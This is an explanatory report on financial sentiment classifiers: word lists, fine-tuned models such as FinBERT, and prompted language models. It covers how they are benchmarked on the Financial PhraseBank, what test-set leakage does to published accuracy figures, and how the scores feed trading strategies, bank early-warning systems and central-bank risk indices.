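# Sentiment and opinion classifiers in financial markets: how reliable they are, and how they are tested, monitored and regulated

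## What is a financial sentiment classifier?

A financial sentiment classifier is a program that rates a text about a company, a market or an economy as good or bad news. The text may be a headline, a passage from an annual report, the transcript of a call in which managers discuss quarterly results with analysts, or a post on a message board. The output is either a label (positive, neutral or negative) or a number, often between −1 and +1. Banks, funds and data vendors run these programs because companies and commentators publish far more each day than any team can read, and because a number can be used directly in a trading rule or a risk report.

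There are three kinds of financial sentiment classifier. Word-list programs count positive and negative words. Fine-tuned classifiers are language models trained further on labelled financial sentences. Prompted language models are general-purpose models that users instruct in plain language. The newer kinds have not replaced the older ones, and *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) tests all three side by side.

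The example for each family is the same sentence: "The company narrowed its net loss to 3 million from 8 million." Anyone who knows a little accounting would call this good news because the company, though still losing money, is losing 5 million less than before.

### What the score is a score of

"Sentiment" can mean several things, and a classifier that is good at measuring one may be useless for another. Tone is the mood of the wording, regardless of whom it concerns. Target-level sentiment is how positive or negative a text is about one named company, so a single text can have a different sentiment for each company. A report that Airbus has won a large order from an old Boeing customer is cheerful in tone, good for Airbus and bad for Boeing. *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019) used a target-level dataset, FiQA, which has 1,174 headlines and tweets, each with a named target and a score from −1 to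 1.

An opinion or stance is a position on what will or should happen. A bullish post predicts that a price will rise, and a bearish one that it will fall. A central-bank statement is hawkish if it leans towards higher interest rates and dovish if it leans towards lower ones. Stance and tone can easily differ, since a central banker who praises a booming economy may be preparing listeners for a rate rise. Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (*Journal of Finance*, 2007) describes an early study of stance in which Antweiler and Frank (2004) sorted chat-room messages about stocks into "buy", "sell" and "hold".

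Traders mostly care about how news will affect a price, and the words alone may not be enough to tell. In *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) explain that a jobs report that beats forecasts can raise share prices when inflation is falling, but lower them in an overheating economy, where it makes a rate rise more likely. They also describe a proposal to label news only by its likely effect on the price, so that an admiring article counts as neutral if it would not lead anyone to trade.

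The example sentence is neutral in tone, favourable to the company and expresses no stance. Its effect on the share price is uncertain. If analysts had forecast a loss of 1 million, the shares would probably fall.

The standard benchmark, the Financial PhraseBank, falls between these definitions. For *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) took its roughly 4,800 sentences from English-language news on companies listed in Helsinki, and five to eight people with a business education labelled each one. The annotators judged, as an investor would, whether the news might raise or lower the stock price, using only the sentence and no prior knowledge of the company. The labels are therefore guesses at a price effect that ignore market expectations, which in practice makes them close to target-level sentiment. A classifier trained on them reproduces that definition, even if its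 users interpret the output differently.

### Word lists

The method's use in finance is largely due to Tetlock, who applied it to columns from 1984 to 1999 of "Abreast of the Market", the *Wall Street Journal*'s daily review of share trading. A program counted the words in each column that fell into each of 77 categories of the Harvard psychosocial dictionary, a word classification from outside finance. Because the categories overlap, Tetlock used principal components analysis to find the weighted sum of the counts that varied most from day to day. Only four categories had positive weights in that sum (negative words, weak words, words of failure and words of falling), and Tetlock named the sum pessimism. The weights for each year came from the previous year's data, so each day's score used only information available to traders at the time.

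When pessimism in the column rose by one standard deviation, the Dow Jones index's return the next day was 8.1 basis points lower. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a small effect of 0.081%, though it is larger than the index's average daily gain of 5.4 basis points. Prices recovered 6.8 of the 8.1 basis points over the rest of the trading week. Tetlock took the recovery as evidence that the column tracked investors' mood and contained no new facts about company values, since a price fall caused by real information should not reverse. The Dow also influenced the column, which became more pessimistic after a 1% fall in the index. The result depended heavily on data from the 1990s, and the link was much weaker in the first half of the sample.

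The Harvard dictionary fits company filings badly. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied it to 50,115 annual reports (form 10-K) that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Of all the negative words it counted, 73.8% were words that are not usually negative in finance. In ordinary speech a liability is a drawback, but in a filing it is an amount the company owes, and every balance sheet has some. "Tax", "cost", "board" and "vice" (as in vice-president) are miscounted in the same way. Other words in the negative count reflect a company's industry. "Mine" made up more than a quarter of the count in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, and "cancer" is the tenth most common Harvard negative word in drug makers' filings. Sorting stocks by these counts would therefore partly sort them by industry.

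To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald listed every word in the filings, judged the most likely financial meaning of each one that occurred in at least 5% of them, and added its inflections. This gave 2,337 negative words and 353 positive ones, and fewer than half of the negative words are also in the Harvard dictionary. They wanted a long list because managers who knew of a short one would avoid its words. They do not count a positive word if "no", "not" or one of four similar words appears within the three words before it. They did not check negative words this way because they reasoned that companies seldom write things like "not terrible earnings". They treat "increase" and "decrease" as ambiguous, since an increase in revenues is good news and an increase in costs is bad news, but they include "decline" in the negative list.

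They tested the list against excess returns, meaning a stock's return minus the market's over the same period, here the four days starting with the filing. When they sorted filings into five groups by share of negative words, the median excess return fell steadily from the least negative group to the most negative. The Harvard counts showed no such pattern. There is a link, but it is weak. Their regressions, which included controls for company size, industry and other factors, explained about 2.5% of the variation in returns.

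The list has changed since then. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* gives the year each sentiment word was added or removed. The 2014 version, as copied in quanteda's *data_dictionary_LoughranMcDonald*, has 2,355 negative words. Two firms that both use "the Loughran-McDonald list" may therefore be counting slightly different words.

For the example sentence, the counting rule is in the online supplement, where Loughran and McDonald (2011), in the *Internet Appendix* to their article, keep only strings of two or more letters. The numerals drop out and ten words remain: the, company, narrowed, its, net, loss, to, million, from, million. "Loss" is the most frequent negative word in the filings. Assuming that "narrowed" is on neither list, the arithmetic is:

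- negative share = negative words / all words = 1/10 = 10%
- net tone = (positive − negative) / all words = (0 − 1)/10 = −0.10
- polarity = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative) = (0 − 1)/(0 + 1) = −1

An average 10-K has 1.39% negative words, so this measure scores a piece of good news as about seven times as negative as a typical annual report. The method removes numerals before counting words, so changing the two figures cannot alter the score.

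Common words also swamp rare ones. "Loss" occurs 1.79 million times in the filings, "aggravates" ten times. Loughran and McDonald therefore tried a weighted count, in which a word that occurs tf times in a document of average word count a gets the weight

w = (1 + log tf) / (1 + log a) × log(N / df),

where N is the number of documents and df the number that contain the word. "Loss" appears in over 90% of filings, so its last factor is at most about 0.1; for "aggravates" it is about 8. With these weights the Harvard list did as well as the financial one, which suggests that much of the gain from the specialised vocabulary lay in getting rid of a few very frequent wrong words.

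A word list can handle direction if someone writes rules for it. Malo and colleagues marked financial terms as good or bad when they rise (operating profit is "positive-if-up", a liability "negative-if-up") and kept separate lists of words for upward and downward movement. With "loss" as negative-if-up and "narrowed" as a downward word, a narrowed loss comes out positive. But a text with no listed words still scores zero, the same as a balanced one. This is common in short texts. When Terblanche and Marivate (2021), in *Loughran McDonald-SA-2020 Sentiment Word List*, applied the original lists to 808 articles about the South African company Sasol, only 37% of the headlines contained a listed word.

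### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier learns from examples which wordings go with which label. Araci's FinBERT, among the most widely used, starts from BERT, a general language model that Google researchers pretrained on more than 3.5 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Pretraining needs no human labels. It hides 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the network adjusts its 110 million parameters to predict them. The network also learns to tell whether one sentence follows another in the source text. The pretrained model represents each token as a list of 768 numbers that depends on the words around it, so "loss" after "narrowed" has a different representation from "loss" after "record".

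Araci next continued the pretraining on 46,143 Reuters news articles to adapt the network to financial prose, which changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. To classify sentiment, Araci added a small output layer on top of the marker that BERT places at the start of every text, and trained the network on 3,101 labeled sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. Because about 60% of the sentences are neutral, Araci gave errors on the rarer classes more weight in training. Araci also trained only the top layers at first and gradually added the lower ones, because a large model that trains too fast on a small dataset loses much of what it learned in pretraining.

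The output layer produces one raw number z for each class, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the three into probabilities that sum to one:

p(class) = exp(z of that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes.

If the raw numbers for the example sentence were 2.0 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.5 for negative (invented figures), the probabilities would be 72%, 12% and 16%. The label would be "positive", and a user who wants a single score could subtract the negative probability from the positive one to get 0.56.

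FinBERT is less certain to classify this sentence correctly than the invented figures suggest. Araci reports a similar sentence from the test data, which compared a pre-tax loss of 0.3 million euros with a loss of 2.2 million in an earlier quarter. Annotators had labelled it positive, but the model labelled it negative. That sentence has no word for the direction of change, and Araci found that the most common errors came from comparing figures without such a word. The word "narrowed" in the original example ought to help.

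The name FinBERT can mislead anyone comparing results, because Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) gave it to a different model, which they pretrained on a large collection of financial communications.

### Prompted language models

A general language model can classify sentiment from a prompt, without anyone training a classifier. Bisharat and Hean gave four downloadable models, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, the same instruction to classify text as positive, neutral or negative. The model generates its answer token by token, selecting each from a probability distribution, and a short program converts the answer into a label. Users can calculate a score by assigning +1 to positive, 0 to neutral and −1 to negative, then averaging over many texts. On the PhraseBank, the best of the four models matched a fine-tuned classifier that had not been trained on those sentences.

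For the example, the prompt might be "Is this sentence positive, neutral or negative for the company?" A capable model should answer "positive", because its training text includes many shrinking losses that writers treat as good news. The user can change the task by changing the question. If asked about the tone, the model might reasonably answer "neutral", and if asked whether the shares will rise, it can't answer well without the analysts' forecast. For each of these tasks, a word-list method would need a new list and a fine-tuned classifier would need new labelled data.

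A fine-tuned classifier always returns three probabilities, while a prompted model returns text. To get a probability from a prompted model, an operator must either use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answer tokens, which some commercial services do not expose, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which it generates as text like the rest of its answer.

### Measures of a classifier and of a trade

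Accuracy is the share of texts for which the program's label matches the one that people gave. It flatters a program when one class dominates. In the PhraseBank, where 59% of sentences are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" is 59% accurate. The F1 score corrects for this. For the negative class, say, precision is the share of texts labelled negative that really are negative, recall is the share of truly negative texts that the program finds, and

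F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The always-neutral program has an F1 of about 0.75 on neutral texts and zero on the other two classes, so its macro F1 is about 0.25.

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the texts it scores as 80% positive should be positive. A common summary is the expected calibration error. It is calculated by sorting predictions into bands by stated probability, then averaging the gaps between each band's average stated probability and its actual accuracy, with each band weighted by its number of texts.

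A trader with a long position owns an asset and gains when its price rises. To take a short position, a trader borrows shares, sells them and later buys them back to return them, gaining if the price falls. A long-short portfolio holds both, so its return depends mainly on the difference in performance between the two groups. Loughran and McDonald built one from their word counts. Each June from 1997, they bought the fifth of companies with the fewest negative words in the previous year's filing, shorted the fifth with the most, and held both positions for twelve months. After adjustment for four known drivers of stock returns, the portfolio earned about 17 basis points a month, too little to distinguish from chance.

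The information coefficient can be calculated without building a portfolio. It is the correlation between the scores of all stocks on one day and their subsequent returns, usually averaged over many days. A value of 1 would mean a perfect correlation, and 0 means no correlation.

The Sharpe ratio sets a strategy's gains against their unevenness:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns,

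where the risk-free rate is what short-term government debt pays. To put a ratio from daily returns on a yearly footing, analysts multiply it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. A strategy that earns 5 basis points a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 50, has a daily ratio of 0.1 and a yearly one of about 1.6. If each day's trading costs 3 basis points, the yearly ratio drops to about 0.6.

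## How are the scores used in trading and risk analysis?

To trade on sentiment scores, a firm needs rules for which news to use, when to act on it, how much to buy and how much to allow for costs. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) sets out such rules for US shares and applies them to news from the data vendor Refinitiv for January 2010 to January 2026. The example below applies these rules to the sentence from the previous section, "Norvale narrows net loss to 3 million from 8 million." Norvale and its figures are invented, but the rules and limits are Kirtac's.

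### From headline to order

The vendor stamps every item with its release time, which determines when the firm may trade on it. News that comes out before 09:30 New York time, when the exchange opens, can affect that day's portfolio. Later news can affect only the next trading day's. Without this rule, a simulation could credit the strategy with a price rise that happened before anyone could have acted on the news. The Norvale headline appears at 16:20 on a Tuesday, so the firm can trade on it on Wednesday at the earliest.

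The firm must then match the item to a share, which takes more than finding a company's name in the text. In *Predicting bank's distress using AI and NLP on financial news*, Kouris, Arranz Barquero and colleagues (2025), who work on banking supervision at the European Central Bank, give the example of a headline about UBS analysts raising their price target for Apple. Their program filed it under UBS, though the news is about Apple. Kirtac avoids some of these errors by discarding every story that covers more than one company, which probably also removes most takeover news.

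News agencies often send out the same story several times. Kirtac compares each article with those about the same company from the previous five trading days and drops it if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.80. (This measure is 1 for identical texts and lower the less they have in common.) This removes a second agency's copy of the Norvale headline at 16:24 but keeps a report at 07:45 on Wednesday that Norvale has renewed a supply contract. That report also counts for Wednesday because it came out before the opening.

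These filters, and a last one for shares that are too hard to trade, removed more than two-thirds of Kirtac's news:

| Stage | News items left | Share of original | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US items | 3,129,924 | 100% | 5,218 |
| About a single company | 1,985,135 | 63% | 4,604 |
| Repeats removed | 1,122,475 | 36% | 4,101 |
| Tradable shares only | 973,481 | 31% | 3,452 |

The last filter requires, among other things, at least $50,000 of daily trading in the share. Kirtac's results therefore apply to the remaining 31% of the news and may not hold for the rest.

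The classifier then scores the two remaining Norvale stories. The score is

s = P(y = 1 | x, θ),

the probability that the label y is 1, given the text x and the model's parameters θ. The label does not come from a person's judgement of the text. It is 1 if the share beat the market over three trading days, starting with the first day on which the firm could have traded, and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.81 is thus an estimated 81% chance of beating the market. A classifier trained on the Financial PhraseBank might also output 0.81, but there it would be the estimated chance that human annotators would call the text positive.

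Raw scores are often too high or too low, so the next step calibrates them:

s̃ = g(s).

Kirtac fits the function g on news from January to May 2024, which is in neither the training data nor the final test. If the stocks in stories with scores near 0.81 beat the market only 72% of the time, g turns 0.81 into 0.72. Suppose it also turns the contract story's 0.64 into 0.60.

The system averages each company's calibrated scores for the day so that a company doesn't get a larger position just because it had more stories. Later stories get more weight. With invented weights of 0.4 and 0.6, Norvale's score for Wednesday is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.65. Kirtac also tried using only the last story, or only the one with the most confident score.

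The score matters only in comparison with those of other shares:

r = rank of s̃ within E,

where E is the set of shares eligible for trading that day. The strategy buys the fifth of shares with the highest scores and shorts the fifth with the lowest. If there are 400 eligible shares and Norvale ranks 31st, it is in the top 80 and the strategy buys it. On a day with more good news about other companies, the same 0.65 might lead to no trade.

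A limit on the size of each trade keeps the strategy from moving the price too much:

|Δq| × P ≤ λ × ADV,

where Δq is the change in the number of shares held, P is the price, ADV is the daily trading volume in dollars and λ is the largest fraction of it that the strategy may trade, here 10%. Larger companies get larger positions. Suppose Norvale's target is $1 million, or 50,000 shares at $20. If $6 million of its shares change hands each day, the limit is $600,000, and the strategy buys only 30,000 shares. Kirtac found that the limit binds most often in small, thinly traded companies. Those are also the companies whose next-day returns the scores predicted best, so a large fund could capture only part of the effect.

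The last formula subtracts trading costs:

R(net) = R(gross) − c × Σ|Δw|,

where R is the portfolio's return, Δw is the change in a share's weight in the portfolio, the sum runs over all shares, and c is the cost of trading, 5 basis points. Buying $600,000 of Norvale costs $300, and selling it later costs about the same. The price must therefore rise by about 10 basis points before the trade makes any money. Tetlock's 8.1-basis-point effect would be too small to cover costs at this rate. Kirtac reports that the strategy made money after costs with all five language models tested and lost money with the Loughran-McDonald word list.

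### Who supplies the scores and who trades on them

Many firms buy scores instead of computing them. RavenPack, one of the main vendors, uses a program to process every article on the Dow Jones Newswire. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) reports that subscribers receive the results about 300 milliseconds after an article comes out. They get a sentiment score from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and a relevance score for each company in the article. A bank that only advises on a takeover typically has a relevance score of about 20, and RavenPack recommends using only relevance scores of 90 or more.

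The researchers learned who subscribes partly from RavenPack's own managers, who have a commercial interest in the answer. Share prices offer more independent evidence. RavenPack has rerun improved versions of its program on old articles, so the researchers could compare the relevance score subscribers received at the time with a more accurate one for the same article. When RavenPack had mistakenly scored an article as highly relevant, share prices reacted, then corrected after about 30 seconds. A person reading such an article would have had little reason to trade, so the likely cause is programs trading on the score.

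For relevant articles, the share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher when RavenPack had labelled the article correctly than when it had wrongly marked it as unimportant. The gap did not exist before April 2009, when RavenPack started selling the scores.

Asset managers have published accounts of how they use sentiment scores, which also serve as advertising. According to AXA IM's *How understanding sentiment can help improve investment outcomes*, the firm runs FinBERT on transcripts of companies' earnings calls to score how positive managers sound and how much their language has changed since the previous call. The result feeds into its momentum factor, which normally favours shares whose prices have been rising. The evidence of a benefit is thin. AXA IM staff labelled 300 *Financial Times* headlines, and FinBERT matched 81.7%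 of the labels, against 54.0% for the Loughran-McDonald word list. But headlines are very different from managers' spoken answers, and the test did not measure returns. AXA IM also writes that the Loughran-McDonald list treats "liability" as negative, but Loughran and McDonald made the list to correct that mistake.

Quoniam, another asset manager, uses language models on a much larger scale. Markus Ebner of Quoniam said in Markets Media Europe's *This Week from Trader TV* (2026) that the firm processes over 1.5 million articles a day to produce signals for stock-index futures, bonds and currencies. According to *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM* (Lipsky, 2026), the upgraded system bases its scores on the forward-looking parts of the news, which are more informative.

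The volume of articles limits the choice of model. Kirtac's largest model, a version of LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, processed 8.9 articles a second. At that speed, one copy would need almost two days to process one day of Quoniam's articles. FinBERT, which processed 117.6 articles a second, would need about three and a half hours.

Researchers also use vendors' sentiment scores to study hedge funds that may never have bought them. In *How does public sentiment on the economy affect hedge fund returns?*, Livingston (2026) interviews Timothy Simin, a finance professor at Penn State. Simin and colleagues built an index of public sentiment from a vendor's data, the Thomson Reuters MarketPsych Indices, and found that hedge funds that bet against public sentiment tended to do better than those that followed it. This finding is about the funds' positions and doesn't show whether they used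 any such scores.

The broker Interactive Brokers offers private investors a tutorial with program code. The method starts from shares with strong recent returns, uses a language model to score whether the news supports the trend, and shifts the portfolio's weights towards shares with higher scores. The tutorial is not evidence that customers trade this way.

Firms often combine the scores with other information, as AXA IM does. Correctly classifying today's news is unlikely to be enough on its own, since even seeing the news a day early seems to help little. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which a wealth manager showed participants the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and let them bet on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They guessed the direction correctly 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money. Some newer systems have no separate scoring step.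 Instead, language models in different roles, such as news analyst and risk evaluator, jointly produce the trading decision.

### Warnings about borrowers, banks and economies

Banks use early-warning systems to spot borrowers who may be getting into trouble before they miss a payment. Company accounts usually come out only every few months, but news comes out every day. *Risk detection through LLMs* (Sehanovic) describes how Erste Bank in Austria uses language models to monitor the media. The results go to staff as e-mail briefings and dashboards, and into the bank's early-warning system.

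Two academic studies suggest that such scores help predict credit risk. *Can news predict firm bankruptcy?* (2025) found that measures based on Dow Jones Newswires articles add to what financial variables already explain. ChatGPT's scores worked better than those of FinBERT or word lists, and full articles worked better than headlines. *The influence of sentiment analysis in enhancing early warning system model* (2025) found that adding sentiment made predictions of borrowers' credit quality more accurate, though accuracy fell for predictions further ahead, with or without sentiment.

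Kouris and colleagues built Cassandra, a trial system for bank supervisors that estimates from news headlines alone whether a bank will be in distress within two months. Distress includes bailouts, forced mergers and bankruptcies. The system scores each headline with several word lists and language models, then calculates moving averages and other statistics from the scores. Another model uses these statistics to estimate the probability of distress.

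The researchers trained the model on data from 2007 to 2015, tuned it on 2016 to 2018, and tested it on 2019 to 2023. The test data had seven cases of distress and 4,951 observations of healthy banks, one per bank per month. The two best versions each caught six of the seven cases, with 328 and 487 false alarms. The presentation reports this as 85% accuracy, but the figure is the share of distress cases caught, and one more miss would have reduced it to 71%. For the version with fewer false alarms, 6 of 334 warnings were correct.

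Central banks also use news to monitor whole economies. In *A SPOT in the dark*, an ECB working paper from July 2026, Kellner, Lang and colleagues built an index of severe risks, rather than tone, from more than a million *Financial Times* articles published since 2005. They prompted GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to find articles about events that could severely damage the euro-area economy or financial system in the following year, and to rate each event's probability and severity from 0 to 3. The index is the average of probability times severity over all articles, counting articles that describe no such event as zero. For example, if one of ten articles has ratings of 2 and 3, another has 1 and 1, and the rest count as zero, the index is (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7.

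The index peaked around the start of the global financial crisis, the euro-area debt crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Kellner and colleagues also added it to a growth-at-risk model, which estimates how bad economic growth could be in an unfavourable scenario. The index improved that model's fit more than established indices of financial stress, policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk did. But GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023, so they probably include accounts of which earlier threats turned into crises. The prompts told GPT-4o-mini to use only information in the article, but what it learned in training may still have affected the ratings.

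*AI and quant investing* (Stroh, 2025), by the head of research at Quoniam, reports a backtest (a simulation on past data) in which a language model scored how hawkish or dovish central banks' statements were. The scores determined long and short positions in government-bond futures for six countries from January 2011 to April 2025. The strategy returned 4.4% a year, compared with 2.7% for an older machine-learning method, and combining the two returned 5.0%. Stroh does not name the model or say whether the returns are after trading costs, so it is hard to know how much of the gain an investor would have received.

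### What a mistake costs

Suppose a classifier scores the Norvale headline as bad news, as a word list would because of the word "loss". The cost depends on what happens next. A program that trades within a second would sell the shares before anyone could step in, and if the price recovered half a minute later, it would have to buy them back at a higher price.

Kirtac's daily strategy leaves a few hours, but it is still automatic. If the error moved Norvale from 31st to 350th out of 400, the strategy would short $600,000 of shares that it should have bought. If the price then rose by 1%, the fund would lose $6,000 instead of gaining $6,000. A smaller error that moved Norvale from 31st to 70th would cost nothing, because the strategy buys everything in the top 80.

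An analyst who received the headline in an e-mail briefing would notice the mistake on reading it. On a credit watch-list, the error would prompt someone to spend time checking Norvale's accounts and then remove the flag. The opposite error is worse in both cases, because if the classifier scores bad news as neutral, the story may never reach anyone who could correct it. This is why Kouris and colleagues prioritised catching distressed banks over avoiding false alarms.

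Traders and bank supervisors can accept very different error rates. A trader who gains or loses 1% on each position and pays 0.1% in total to buy and sell must be right more than 55% of the time to make a profit, because at 55% the average gain of 0.55% − 0.45% = 0.1% only covers the cost. A supervisor can accept warnings that are right one time in 56, as long as catching one distressed bank in time is worth more than 56 checks.

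This assumes that staff check every warning, but people may become less careful when almost all the warnings are false. Cassandra's test data run to May 2023, so there were about six to nine false alarms a month across all the banks, few enough for a small team to investigate each one.

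## How accurate are the classifiers, and what does accuracy measure?

Most published accuracy figures for financial sentiment classifiers come from the Financial PhraseBank. A score of 92% on it means a program gave 92% of the sentences the same label as a small group of people in Finland did. How useful that score is to a trader depends on how those people chose the labels, which of their sentences the test includes, and whether the program's training data included the labels.

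### How the PhraseBank was made

Malo and colleagues began with 10,000 randomly chosen news articles. They discarded every sentence that contained no words from their own lexicon of financial and emotional terms, then drew about 5,000 of the remaining 53,400 for their benchmark. The benchmark therefore has no sentences that convey news entirely in words outside the lexicon.

Three researchers and 13 master's students at Aalto University School of Business did the labelling. After a pilot round, each had a month to label about 1,500 sentences as positive, negative or neutral for the share price. They had a handful of examples and no fixed rules about particular words. They were to label a sentence neutral if it sounded cheerful or gloomy but didn't matter to an investor.

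Malo and colleagues had all 16 annotators label the same 150 sentences to check how consistent the labels were. On average, two annotators gave the same label 74.9% of the time. They almost never confused good news with bad (98.7% agreement) and could usually tell negative from neutral (94.2%), but they agreed on positive versus neutral only 75.2% of the time. Malo and colleagues attribute this to "company glitter", the upbeat wording of routine announcements. In one of their examples, a partnership will give a shipping company the chance to update its fleet and improve its efficiency, which one reader may take as a sign of future savings and another as mere public relations. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, all the annotators came from one institution, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

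Each sentence carries the label that most of its five to eight annotators chose. The data are released in four overlapping sets: 4,846 sentences on which at least half the annotators agreed, 4,217 with at least two-thirds agreement, 3,453 with at least three-quarters, and 2,264 on which they were unanimous. Many researchers test only on the unanimous set because its labels are undisputed. This discards 53% of the sentences, including some that most people would label the same way. If nine in ten people would call a sentence positive, five annotators will all do so 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and eight annotators only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

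The discarded sentences are much harder for classifiers. In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.895 on the unanimous sentences, 0.727 where 75% to 99% of annotators agreed, 0.677 at 66% to 74%, and 0.561 at 50% to 65%. In *FinSentLLM*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that the smaller GPT-4o mini was right on 95.2% of the unanimous sentences and 82.9% of the whole set, which works out at about 72% on the contested ones. Some of this drop comes from the labels rather than the classifier, since a different group of annotators might have labeled the contested sentences differently. But a live news feed contains plenty of promotional company language, so a firm will get less than 95% accuracy on it.

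### Thirteen classifiers on the unanimous sentences

Bisharat and Hean tested twelve classifiers on the 2,264 unanimous sentences, then added Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, to check whether a stronger model would change the results. The table adds a program that always answers "neutral". The figures in brackets are the sizes of the prompted models in billions of parameters.

| Classifier | Type | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 (%) |
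|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Word list | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| VADER | Word list | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Always "neutral" | For comparison | 61 | 25 |
| Loughran-McDonald | Word list | 64.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 3 (1) | Prompted | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | Prompted | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| Mistral (7) | Prompted | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| FinBERT-Tone | Fine-tuned | 91.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | Prompted | 92.1 | 90.7 |
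| Claude Opus 4.5 | Prompted | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| FinBERT | Fine-tuned | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| FinancialBERT | Fine-tuned | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa-Financial | Fine-tuned | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Fine-tuned | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The general-purpose word lists, TextBlob and VADER, were right less often than a program that ignores the text. The Loughran-McDonald list beat that program by only about three percentage points. When Malo and colleagues ran the same list on the sentences whose labels were unanimous, it correctly identified 12.5% of the positive ones and 16.2% of the negative ones. Most of its accuracy came from scoring sentences as neutral when they contained few or no listed words.

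Bisharat and Hean consider the comparison between Qwen 2.5 and FinBERT-Tone the most informative. FinBERT-Tone was fine-tuned on 10,000 sentences from analysts' reports, not on the PhraseBank. Using McNemar's test, which counts only the sentences that one model got right and the other got wrong, they found no significant difference between Qwen and FinBERT-Tone, or between Qwen and Claude. They conclude that researchers can use free general-purpose models without losing much accuracy.

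That conclusion holds for news sentences but not for every kind of text. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, tested two newer systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev, which return a probability for each label without generating text. On 1,000 sentences from analysts' reports, FinBERT-Tone was 93% accurate, GPT-6 Luna 81% and Jev 79%. FinBERT-Tone had an advantage because it was trained on labelled sentences from analysts' reports, perhaps including some of the test sentences.

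### Test sentences in the training data

A model trained on the test sentences can score well by recalling their labels. Bisharat and Hean warn that this partly explains the results of the two models that scored above 99%, because the models' makers had fine-tuned both on the PhraseBank.

FinBERT has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its 3,101 training sentences are 64% of the PhraseBank, so the 97.2% comes largely from sentences it had already seen. *Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026) reports that Araci's original result was 86% on held-out sentences of all agreement levels. When Karaoglu and Gowda ran FinBERT on the entire PhraseBank, including its training sentences, they got 89.0%. On the unanimous sentences, both figures are 97%. Memorising sentences therefore seems to add about three points on the full set and almost nothing on the unanimous ones. Most of FinBERT's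 lead over FinBERT-Tone probably comes from having learned how these annotators label, which is of little use to a firm that defines good news differently.

Test sentences can also leak into training by accident. Zhang and colleagues combined FinBERT with a second classifier and some hand-written rules, and reported 98.2% accuracy on a combined set of 14,780 "unique" headlines. But 14,780 is the total size of the four overlapping sets (4,846 + 4,217 + 3,453 + 2,264), so every unanimous sentence appears four times. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which a program is trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth. With this much duplication, about nine in ten test items would have had a copy in the training data.

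Their own results support this explanation. They combined the signals either with logistic regression, which is too simple to memorise individual sentences, or with XGBoost, which builds many decision trees and can memorise them. On each of the four sets, where there is no duplication, the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other. On the combined set, logistic regression scored 94.2% and XGBoost 98.2%.

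Leakage is harder to rule out in general-purpose models, because their pretraining data could include the PhraseBank and its labels, which have been public for over a decade. Liu and colleagues admit this possibility. GPT-6 Luna scored 96% on their 1,000 PhraseBank sentences, but 81% on the analysts' reports and 65% on a set of labelled headlines from a 2017 competition. The model may have memorised the PhraseBank, or the other two sets may just be harder or define sentiment differently. Rewording the sentences is one way to check for memorisation, and accuracy falls when researchers do this, as the next section explains.

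### Earnings surprises and next-day returns

Bisharat and Hean also tested whether the scores relate to anything outside the PhraseBank. They used every model to score 221 quarterly earnings releases that 15 large US companies, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Walmart, published between 2022 and mid-2026. They then compared the scores with two outcomes. The earnings surprise is the percentage gap between the reported earnings per share and analysts' average forecast. The next-day return is the change in the share price from the close on the day of the announcement to the close on the next trading day.

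The earnings surprises ranged from −1,534% to +3,121%, probably because some forecasts were so close to zero that even a small difference was a huge percentage. Bisharat and Hean therefore used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. Several of the fine-tuned classifiers had a significant positive correlation with earnings surprises, and FinancialBERT's was the strongest. Mistral, Llama 3.2 and Claude also had positive correlations, though Mistral's and Llama's were less precise. None of the thirteen classifiers had a significant correlation with next-day returns.

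The releases were split into four groups by earnings surprise. The scores matched the direction of the surprise best in the groups with the biggest misses and the biggest beats, and much less well in the two middle groups, where earnings were close to the forecast. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, and each group has only about 55 releases.

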